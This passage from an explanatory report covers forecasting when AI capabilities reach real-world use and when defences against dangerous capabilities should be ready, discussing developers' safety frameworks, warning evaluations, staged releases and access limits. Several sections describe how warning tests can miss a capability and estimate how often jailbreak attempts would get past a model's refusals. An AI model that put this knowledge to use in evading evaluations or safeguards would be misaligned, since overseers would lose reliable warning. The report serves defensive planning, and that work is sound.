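| Code conversion | Trial on real jobs | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | After both |
| House wiring | Better control software | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years | From the start |
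| House wiring | Sturdier robots and a factory to make them | 2 years | 4 years | 7 years | From the start |
| House wiring | Approval by regulators and insurers | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | After both |
| House wiring | Trial on building sites | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | After approval |

Of these figures, only the nine months for better models rests on a measurement. It is the delay between 50% and 80% success implied by METR's time horizons. That delay runs from one model's release to another's, so a forecast needs extra time for release only if the demonstration used an unreleased model.

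The nine months could also be badly wrong for this kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A contractor that needed 90% reliability might therefore wait much longer than one that needed 80%.

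The other figures are assumptions, and those for the robot are the weakest. The closest completed case is the driverless taxi, which took 13 years to go from the last DARPA race to a service open to the public.

### What faster AI progress changes

The next table combines the stages, first as they stand and then assuming AI improves twice as fast, which halves the time needed for better models and better control software. Each date is the earliest at which the chance reaches the stated level.

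| Case | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code conversion | 8 months | 11 months | 17 months | 11.9 months |
| Code conversion, faster AI | 5 months | 6.5 months | 9.5 months | 7.0 months |
| House wiring | 6 years | 9 years | 12 years | 9.3 years |
| House wiring, faster AI | 6 years | 9 years | 12 years | 8.7 years |

Faster progress cuts the contractor's average wait by 41% and the builder's by 7%. The builder's three dates do not move, because the shortcut works in coarse steps and the change is too small to show. Most of the time saved on control software goes to waiting for the factory, which was already the longer stage in most combinations.

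Doubling the speed is a realistic assumption for code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models. But those three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the study doesn't show that progress in robotics has sped up too.

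A flat rule such as "add two years" fails in both cases. Compared with the even-chance dates, its forecast is 13 months too late for the contractor and seven years too early for the builder. "Halve the score" also fails in both cases, although it has some basis, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed its tests. Once a model scores 90% on the conversion test, halving predicts 45%, so the contractor would hold back even if its jobs closely resembled the test. The rule would also predict 45% for a robot that wired 90% of laboratory houses correctly, but the robot couldn't wire any real houses before approval.

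All the dates assume that the event eventually happens. If there is a 25% chance that no builder ever adopts the robot, the chance of a sale within 12 years falls from 92% to 69%, and the time until a sale is more likely than not rises from nine years to ten.

### Adding gaps to a benchmark

The simplest published forecasts extend a trend. Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their scale of AI ability from late 2025 to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. It also doesn't predict when anyone will use the capability.

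*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tried to bridge part of that gap by predicting when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder" internally. By its definition, a company with such a coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

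They first estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people had up to eight hours to attempt. They then listed the differences between those tasks and real work, turned them into a series of milestones, each harder than the last, and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives the medians.

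| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger, more complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

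The list helps show where the disagreement lies. FutureSearch expected AI to manage the longer tasks soonest, but allowed three to six times as long for work with vague goals. The ranges were also very wide, with Lifland's 80% range for longer tasks running from 2 to 144 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic shortened the total because they expected AI to increasingly speed up AI research, then subtracted up to six months because companies have better models internally than in public. This version of the model gave Lifland a median date of December 2028, but he set his overall forecast at 2030 to allow for the model's faults. FutureSearch used the same method and got January 2032. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's overall forecast, which included other considerations, was November 2033.

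Shortening the forecast to account for AI's help with research was the weakest step. An error in the code overstated that help in the middle of the period. In one example, progress ran at 3.06 times the 2024 rate instead of the intended 1.87. The error moved the median by about nine months. Separate revisions in May 2025 moved Lifland's model median 15 months later, to March 2030.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the approach itself. It argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones on the list. The row for anything overlooked is meant to cover this, but Lifland gave it 5.5 months, less than a seventh of his total, which looks small if the objection is right.

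The AI Futures Project's successor, *AI Futures Model* (2025), dropped the list of gaps. It extends METR's time horizon trend to a guessed length at which an AI could replace a company's entire coding staff (an "automated coder"). It then adjusts for growth in computing power, AI's contribution to research, and the possibility that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The new model moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. Most of that change came from better modelling of how much AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence about AI.

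The model has 33 adjustable quantities, many of them guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a version with eight, whose median for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Forecasts from the fuller model soon moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

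A later update from the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second is simple enough to check by hand. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the speed-up beyond normal is u − 1, and the model assumes that this doubles at a steady rate. The time to reach a target U is

time = doubling time × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

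Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which gives about 21 months. But he treats 1.04, the low end of METR's second trial, as something like a lower bound on the present speed. Starting from 1.04 gives 44 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a number that METR's trial could not measure precisely.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, with one exception.

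All these models cover only the developer's own use of AI, which doesn't require persuading customers or waiting for a regulator. The AI Futures Project also makes its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that a government or company might choose. That suits a forecast about AI research, but for a hospital or a builder, the arrival of an automated coder is at most the end of an early stage in putting AI to use.

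### What surveys of researchers measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance that by 2116 every occupation would be fully automatable. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions.

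Both questions included an instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so those 69 years should not be read as the researchers' estimate of deployment lag. The gap is hard to explain in terms of feasibility too, because if machines can do every task in every job, the jobs would already seem to be automatable. The same puzzle appeared in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the mean forecast for full automation of labour was 122 years away.

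Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. Respondents thought about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the question about all occupations, and this may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may have ignored the instruction and imagined real adoption. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

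Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Researchers asked for the year by which tasks had a given chance of being automated put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by fixed years put it 34 years away. Effects this large make the survey weak evidence for any particular date.

Its questions about individual tasks are more useful because they define the event. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, if it chose to. A task becomes feasible at or before its demonstration, so a forecaster still has to add every later stage. Researchers expected wiring a new home to become feasible in 17 years, or about 2040. Adding the invented stages above gives an even chance of a first sale by about 2049.

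### From test scores to attacks

For misuse, planners may want to know how much harm to expect as well as when the first case will occur. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks from benchmark scores. An early version, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used one scenario with six steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they calculate

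expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues divide an attack into standard steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and estimate the chance of each step given success at the one before. They multiply these to get the attack's overall chance of success, which is one of the four quantities multiplied to give the expected damage. Experts then judge how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular benchmark task. Because the quantities are multiplied, if AI raised each of the four by half, the expected damage would be about five times as large.

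Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgements for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, too many to repeat for every scenario, so Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented experts for the other scenarios. Where they could compare the two, the model's estimates of the chances at each step were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

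In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The most contested inputs were the number of attackers and the damage they would do, neither of which hacking benchmarks measure.

The calculation also includes no dates. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI and that defences stay the same. A forecast would have to add the time until attackers get such a model, perhaps four to seven months if they wait for published weights, and the time they take to build it into their operations. Improvements to defences during that time would reduce the damage.

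### How past forecasts did

A forecast can ignore the lag, exaggerate it, or misjudge how fast AI itself will improve. The table has examples of each.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin: ordinary people will experience driverless cars | 2012 | By 2017 | Public service in the suburbs of one city in 2020 |
| *AI 2027*: China combines its AI projects under state direction | April 2025 | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by then |
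| Survey: Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | Around the start of 2025 | 2% by the end of 2025 | About 0.6% |
| Survey: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Around the start of 2025 | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Grace and colleagues: AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem | Autumn 2023 | Even chance by about 2050 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

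The two survey rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which analyses the answers of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. They predicted benchmarks well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

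Knowing the scores did not help them much in predicting the consequences. They expected the public to worry sooner than it did and underestimated how soon customers would pay. A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence reported a similar record, with predictions for 2025 that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Revenue is more direct evidence of deployment than a test score, though it does not prove that customers depend on a product.

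A fair judgment of these errors depends on what the forecasters could have known at the time. Brin could have known that the roughly 300,000 miles Google's cars had driven by 2012 were far too few to show how safe the cars were. When Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that people stop training radiologists, he could have found out that radiologists do more than read scans. Listing the remaining stages would have shown both men the problem when they made their forecasts.

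The revenue error was harder to avoid. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year, but even tripling from the true figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Extending the recent trend was reasonable, but respondents treated it as more certain than it was.

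The mathematics forecast missed in a different way, because it was about when the demonstration would happen, not how long real-world use would take to follow. An even chance by 2050 allows for earlier dates, so one early success cannot show that the odds were wrong. But experts have also predicted progress that was too slow on easier questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel has since raised its expectations of AI's impact.

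The 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to "high" during 2025. It did, but the result is too ambiguous to score as an error. The rating reflects OpenAI's own judgement of its models, and Active Site's laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025. People who doubted that AI would soon help beginners with laboratory work may therefore have been right, even if they wrongly expected the rating to stay the same.

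The AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, fits the general pattern. The project found that events have moved at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and it judged public attention to be the scenario's largest error. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The events furthest behind schedule depend on governments and public opinion.

### Correlated stages, few cases and unusual demonstrations

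The calculations for the contractor and the builder treated the stages as independent, but one cause often affects several stages. A serious accident with a wiring robot would delay the approval, frighten insurers and lengthen the trial. If all four of the builder's stages were short, middling or long together, the chance of a 14-year wait would rise from 3% to 30%, and the chance of a four-year wait from 1% to 30%. The real chances lie between these figures, so the 80% range of six to 12 years is too narrow. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this by correlating the lengths of their gaps, so that if one was long, the others tended to be long too. Murray and colleagues took all the inputs for each simulated case from a single expert, so that a pessimist's estimates were used together.

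There are also few completed cases to set the ranges from. If a forecaster knows of n similar cases, and the new one is no different in kind, the chance that it will take longer than all of them is 1/(n + 1). With five past cases, that is one in six, so the longest known delay is too short to serve as the "long" figure, which should leave only a 10% chance of a longer delay. For wiring robots n is zero, and for driverless taxis it is one or two.

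The demonstrations that attract attention are rarely typical. Suppose 100 teams each have a system that works 20% of the time, and each team tries it three times. Any given team has a 0.8% chance of succeeding all three times, but there is about a 55% chance that at least one team will. If only a successful team publishes a video, viewers see a perfect record from a system that fails 80% of the time. Famous results also come disproportionately from mathematics and programming, where developers can train AI against automatic checks, so the short lags between those results and real-world use are a poor guide to other work.

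A forecaster can correct for some of this by asking how many attempts the developer made and who chose the task. If there is no answer, the forecast needs an extra first stage, in which someone else repeats the result on examples the developer did not pick.

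## When to be ready for a dangerous capability

A forecast gives a range of dates when a dangerous capability might arrive, and defenders have to pick one as the deadline for having their defences ready. That deadline should usually be well before the best estimate, because lacking defences when the capability arrives tends to do more harm than having them too soon.

### The readiness rule

Suppose that running defences before anyone needs them costs E a month, and that lacking them once attackers have the capability costs L a month. Now consider moving the deadline back by a month. If the capability has still not arrived, the planner saves E, and if it has, the planner loses L. If F is the chance that the capability has arrived by the deadline, waiting another month makes sense as long as

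(1 − F) × E > F × L.

The two sides are equal when

F = E / (E + L),

so defences should be in place by the date when the chance of arrival reaches that fraction. (Retailers use the same formula to decide how many newspapers to stock.) If being late costs nine times as much as being early, the fraction is one tenth and the deadline is the 10th percentile of the forecast. The median is the right deadline only if the two costs are equal.

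The table applies the rule to an invented forecast that gives a 10% chance of arrival within 6 months, 50% within 18 months and 90% within 54 months.

| Monthly cost of being late, compared with being early | Chance of arrival by the deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 18 months |
| 3 times | 25% | 10 months |
| 9 times | 10% | 6 months |
| 19 times | 5% | 4.4 months |
| 99 times | 1% | 2.5 months |

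A rough estimate of the ratio is enough, since raising it from 9 to 19 makes the deadline less than two months earlier. The early end of the forecast matters more, and it usually has the least evidence behind it. The defences have to be finished by the deadline, so if they take four months to build and the deadline is six months away, work has to start within two months.

### Where the rule breaks down

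The rule assumes that each month of lateness does the same harm, but some harm is irreversible. Suppose the first attack does permanent damage D. The expected damage from waiting another month is then D multiplied by the chance that the capability arrives in that month, so defences should be ready once that chance reaches E/D. If D is 100 times E, the threshold is 1% a month, which the invented forecast reaches after about two months.

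For fraud, by contrast, a later deadline may be reasonable. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests that early incidents could lead banks to spend more on detection before losses became very large. Being late would then do less harm after a few months.

False alarms can also raise the cost of being early above E. A planner who follows the 10% rule will be early nine times out of ten, and the people who pay for the defences may treat this as a mistake and cut the next budget. If the cost of being early doubles as a result, the right fraction rises from 10% to 18%, and the deadline in the example moves from six months to about eight.

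Finally, building the defences may take more time than is left. The planner can still start at once and finish the most useful parts first. AI developers can also delay the capability's arrival by holding back a model.

### If-then commitments and warning tests

Several developers have promised such delays in their safety policies. These promises basically take the form of an *if-then commitment*: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky reserves these commitments for safeguards that are expensive or take a long time to prepare. Developers can adopt cheap ones as soon as a risk seems plausible, which also follows from the readiness rule when E is small.

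Each commitment should be based on a *threat model*, an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which steps AI would make easier. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be safe, but no one could practically test whether it was, so the developer should treat it as dangerous.

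If developers waited until a model had a dangerous capability, they would have no time to prepare. They therefore also test for *precursor capabilities*, milder skills that a model should acquire first. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code.

Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a critical level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes alert thresholds designed to trigger if a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. ConductAtlas quotes Google as saying that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. An alert that stays on from one model to the next gives little idea of how much time is left. Google may raise a threshold if it judges that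 a model is still far from the critical level. This avoids needless alarms but could delay a necessary one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of danger. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI first applied the High rating for hacking to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

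In response to the warning, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and delayed parts of its release. But it had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, as High rather than Critical, which suggests that safeguards during development should start below the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring, one such safeguard, uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

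Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause. Its original policy promised to pause if safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The company argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That concern is reasonable, but planners outside the company can't count on a delay when competition is close.

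### Acting on ambiguous results

Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, rather than the clear signal that developers had hoped a crossed threshold would give everyone. The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Slow laboratory trials have not settled the question.

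In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the danger, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes. The readiness rule supports acting under that uncertainty. If lacking a needed safeguard is nine times as bad as having an unnecessary one, the safeguard is worth having once the chance of danger exceeds 10%.

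The same evidence is much less persuasive to outsiders. Anthropic says its own uncertainty weakened its case when it asked other companies and governments to act. It helps to separate preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) does. A screening signal can justify small, reversible measures, but a burdensome law may need stronger evidence.

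### Whether the warning comes early enough

Testing for a precursor to a dangerous capability gives useful warning only if enough time passes between the two. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption, because no method can predict how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one. A model might also acquire the dangerous capability without showing the precursor. They want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate.

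The time left to prepare after a warning depends heavily on the pace of progress. Suppose a warning triggers when a model can handle tasks one eighth as long as the dangerous ones, which is three doublings away. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level just after a test, and nobody notices until the next test six months later.

| Pace of progress | Time from warning level to danger | Time left after a six-month gap between tests |
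|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months, from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* on hacking tasks in 2025 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Doubling every 4.7 months, AISI's later estimate | 14 months | 8 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate for its mainly software tasks | 11 months | 5 months |

Poor elicitation could use up nearly all of this time. The larger token budget in AISI's hacking tests made as much difference as 2.8 doublings. If testers used the small budget and attackers the large one, less than two months would pass between the warning level and the danger, even at the slowest pace in the table.

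Testing more often helps, but rushed tests are worse tests. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid hurried elicitation. It also admitted that its methods could not confidently establish the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy, which was meant to let a model grow about sixfold in effective computing power between the warning and the danger. If that power grew ninefold a year, an illustrative rate in Anthropic's current policy, the buffer would last about ten months. At double the rate of progress, it would last five, which is less than the interval between tests. (Developers also test major models before release, so the interval matters most for models they use internally.)

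Some evidence suggests that progress is smooth enough for warnings to work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points to a prediction from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%. But a smooth trend in general programming can hide a jump in a more dangerous skill. A jump like Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on Epoch AI's hacking index would use up the whole margin in the table's last row.

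Better tests could measure how close a model is to passing, as well as whether it passes. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, said that very little research addressed this. Her team at Google DeepMind had begun to measure how much human help a model needed to finish a task, hoping to plot how that amount declined and predict when it would reach zero.

### The preparation window

The *preparation window* is the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers use it against them. For hacking skills, it can start when a developer warns defenders about a new model, and it ends no later than when attackers start using an equally capable one. If attackers have to wait for open weights, the access lag of four to seven months is a rough estimate of the window's length. Stolen accounts or leaked weights could shorten it, and an earlier warning would lengthen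 it.

Developers use staged releases to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, then to more defenders. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Google also limited its new model to vetted defenders at first. Money can help smaller organisations take part. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for work on defensive software when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

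Repairing flaws and installing the fixes take time, as finding the flaws does. Suppose the window lasts five months. If it takes one month to vet defenders and connect them to the model, and two more to find and repair the flaws, customers have two months to install the fixes. That is enough for a company with automatic updates, but not for a hospital that needs three years to replace an old system. The hospital would have to use the window for something faster, such as disconnecting the system from the internet.

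In biology, defenders can use the time between demonstration and real-world use to make dangerous materials harder to obtain. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening works best when every supplier has to do it. New laws may not pass in that time, so governments have a good reason to start work on them before any model raises concern.

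### Limiting access or building resilience

The best argument for limiting access is that it is fast, because a handful of companies can restrict the strongest models within days, while millions of organisations have to repair their own systems. Restrictions also protect people who will never install an update. They are especially useful against biological weapons, because a company can block a user faster than anyone can protect a whole population from a new disease.

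Supporters of resilience, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, reply that better defences work whichever model the attacker uses, even one nobody knows about, and remain useful if the forecast is wrong. Restrictions work only until someone offers a similar model without them, and a developer may then relax its own. Google's framework says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing a Google model probably adds little risk.

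Attackers can also get around restrictions. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the model within eight tries. The actual danger is lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and can act against suspicious accounts. Determined states could try to steal the model instead, and Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that security good enough to stop the most capable of them is "currently not possible".

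Limits impose costs on defenders too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

Restricting access and improving defences work best together, because a five-month delay is worth little if nobody uses the time to prepare. The balance between them depends on the threat. In hacking, many defenders need the same skills as attackers and open-weight models follow within months, so access limits mainly give defenders time to make repairs. In biology, few legitimate users need help with the most dangerous steps, so restrictions hinder fewer of them and are worth keeping for as long as they delay even some attackers.

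### What to record beside a test result

A test score alone is not enough to set a deadline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes tests of a single bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, from simulations of a large part of an attack. A model that removes one bottleneck may leave others in place, so a threat modeller should record what the test did not cover. The table lists these gaps for two tests, AISI's simulated Zero Energy network and Active Site's laboratory trial.

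| What to record | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Laboratory trial with mid-2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group that can run an AI agent | A beginner with very little laboratory experience |
| Step made easier | Breaking into a network and taking control | Choosing methods and correcting mistakes |
| Human and physical steps left | Choosing a victim, avoiding its security team, collecting payment | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, doing all the work as one project |
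| Cost of failure | Lost access, then another target | Weeks of lost work and a risk of infection or arrest |
| Elicitation used | Safeguards off, no defenders watching, a median of $168 per run | Filters off, eight weeks, 40% of users never uploaded a picture |

After the hacking test, few steps remain before real-world use, and attackers can repeat most of them cheaply. A company protected only by ordinary security controls may already have missed the deadline to be ready. The steps that remain after the laboratory trial are slower and riskier, but planners should treat the modest benefit seen in that trial as a low estimate of what newer models could offer. Replacing the beginner with a trained biologist would change almost every entry in the trial's column.

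### Complacency and false alarms

Some people object that discounting laboratory results encourages complacency. If officials hear that a test had no active defenders, they may conclude that the danger is years away and do nothing. The objection has some merit, because a model may soon succeed under harder conditions too, as happened with Zero Energy.

Planners should discount the result when making the forecast, then apply the readiness rule to the whole range of dates. Suppose the remaining steps move the median from 6 months to 18 but leave a 10% chance that attackers complete them within six months. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the deadline is still six months away, so the later median is no reason to delay.

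Others worry that planners who treat every laboratory success as an imminent attack will spend money on threats that never appear, and that people will stop listening to them. This is a good reason to publish a probability with each deadline. If no attacks come by June, an official who said they would looks wrong, but one who gave a 10% chance does not. Even if an official issues ten independent warnings at 10% each and those probabilities are exactly right, there is a 35% chance that every deadline will pass without the capability arriving.

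Planners can also reduce the harm from false alarms by starting with measures that would be useful even if AI did not advance, such as faster software updates, tested backups and better disease surveillance. More disruptive measures, such as shutting down a service or withholding a model from legitimate users, can wait for stronger evidence if planners can act quickly once they have it.
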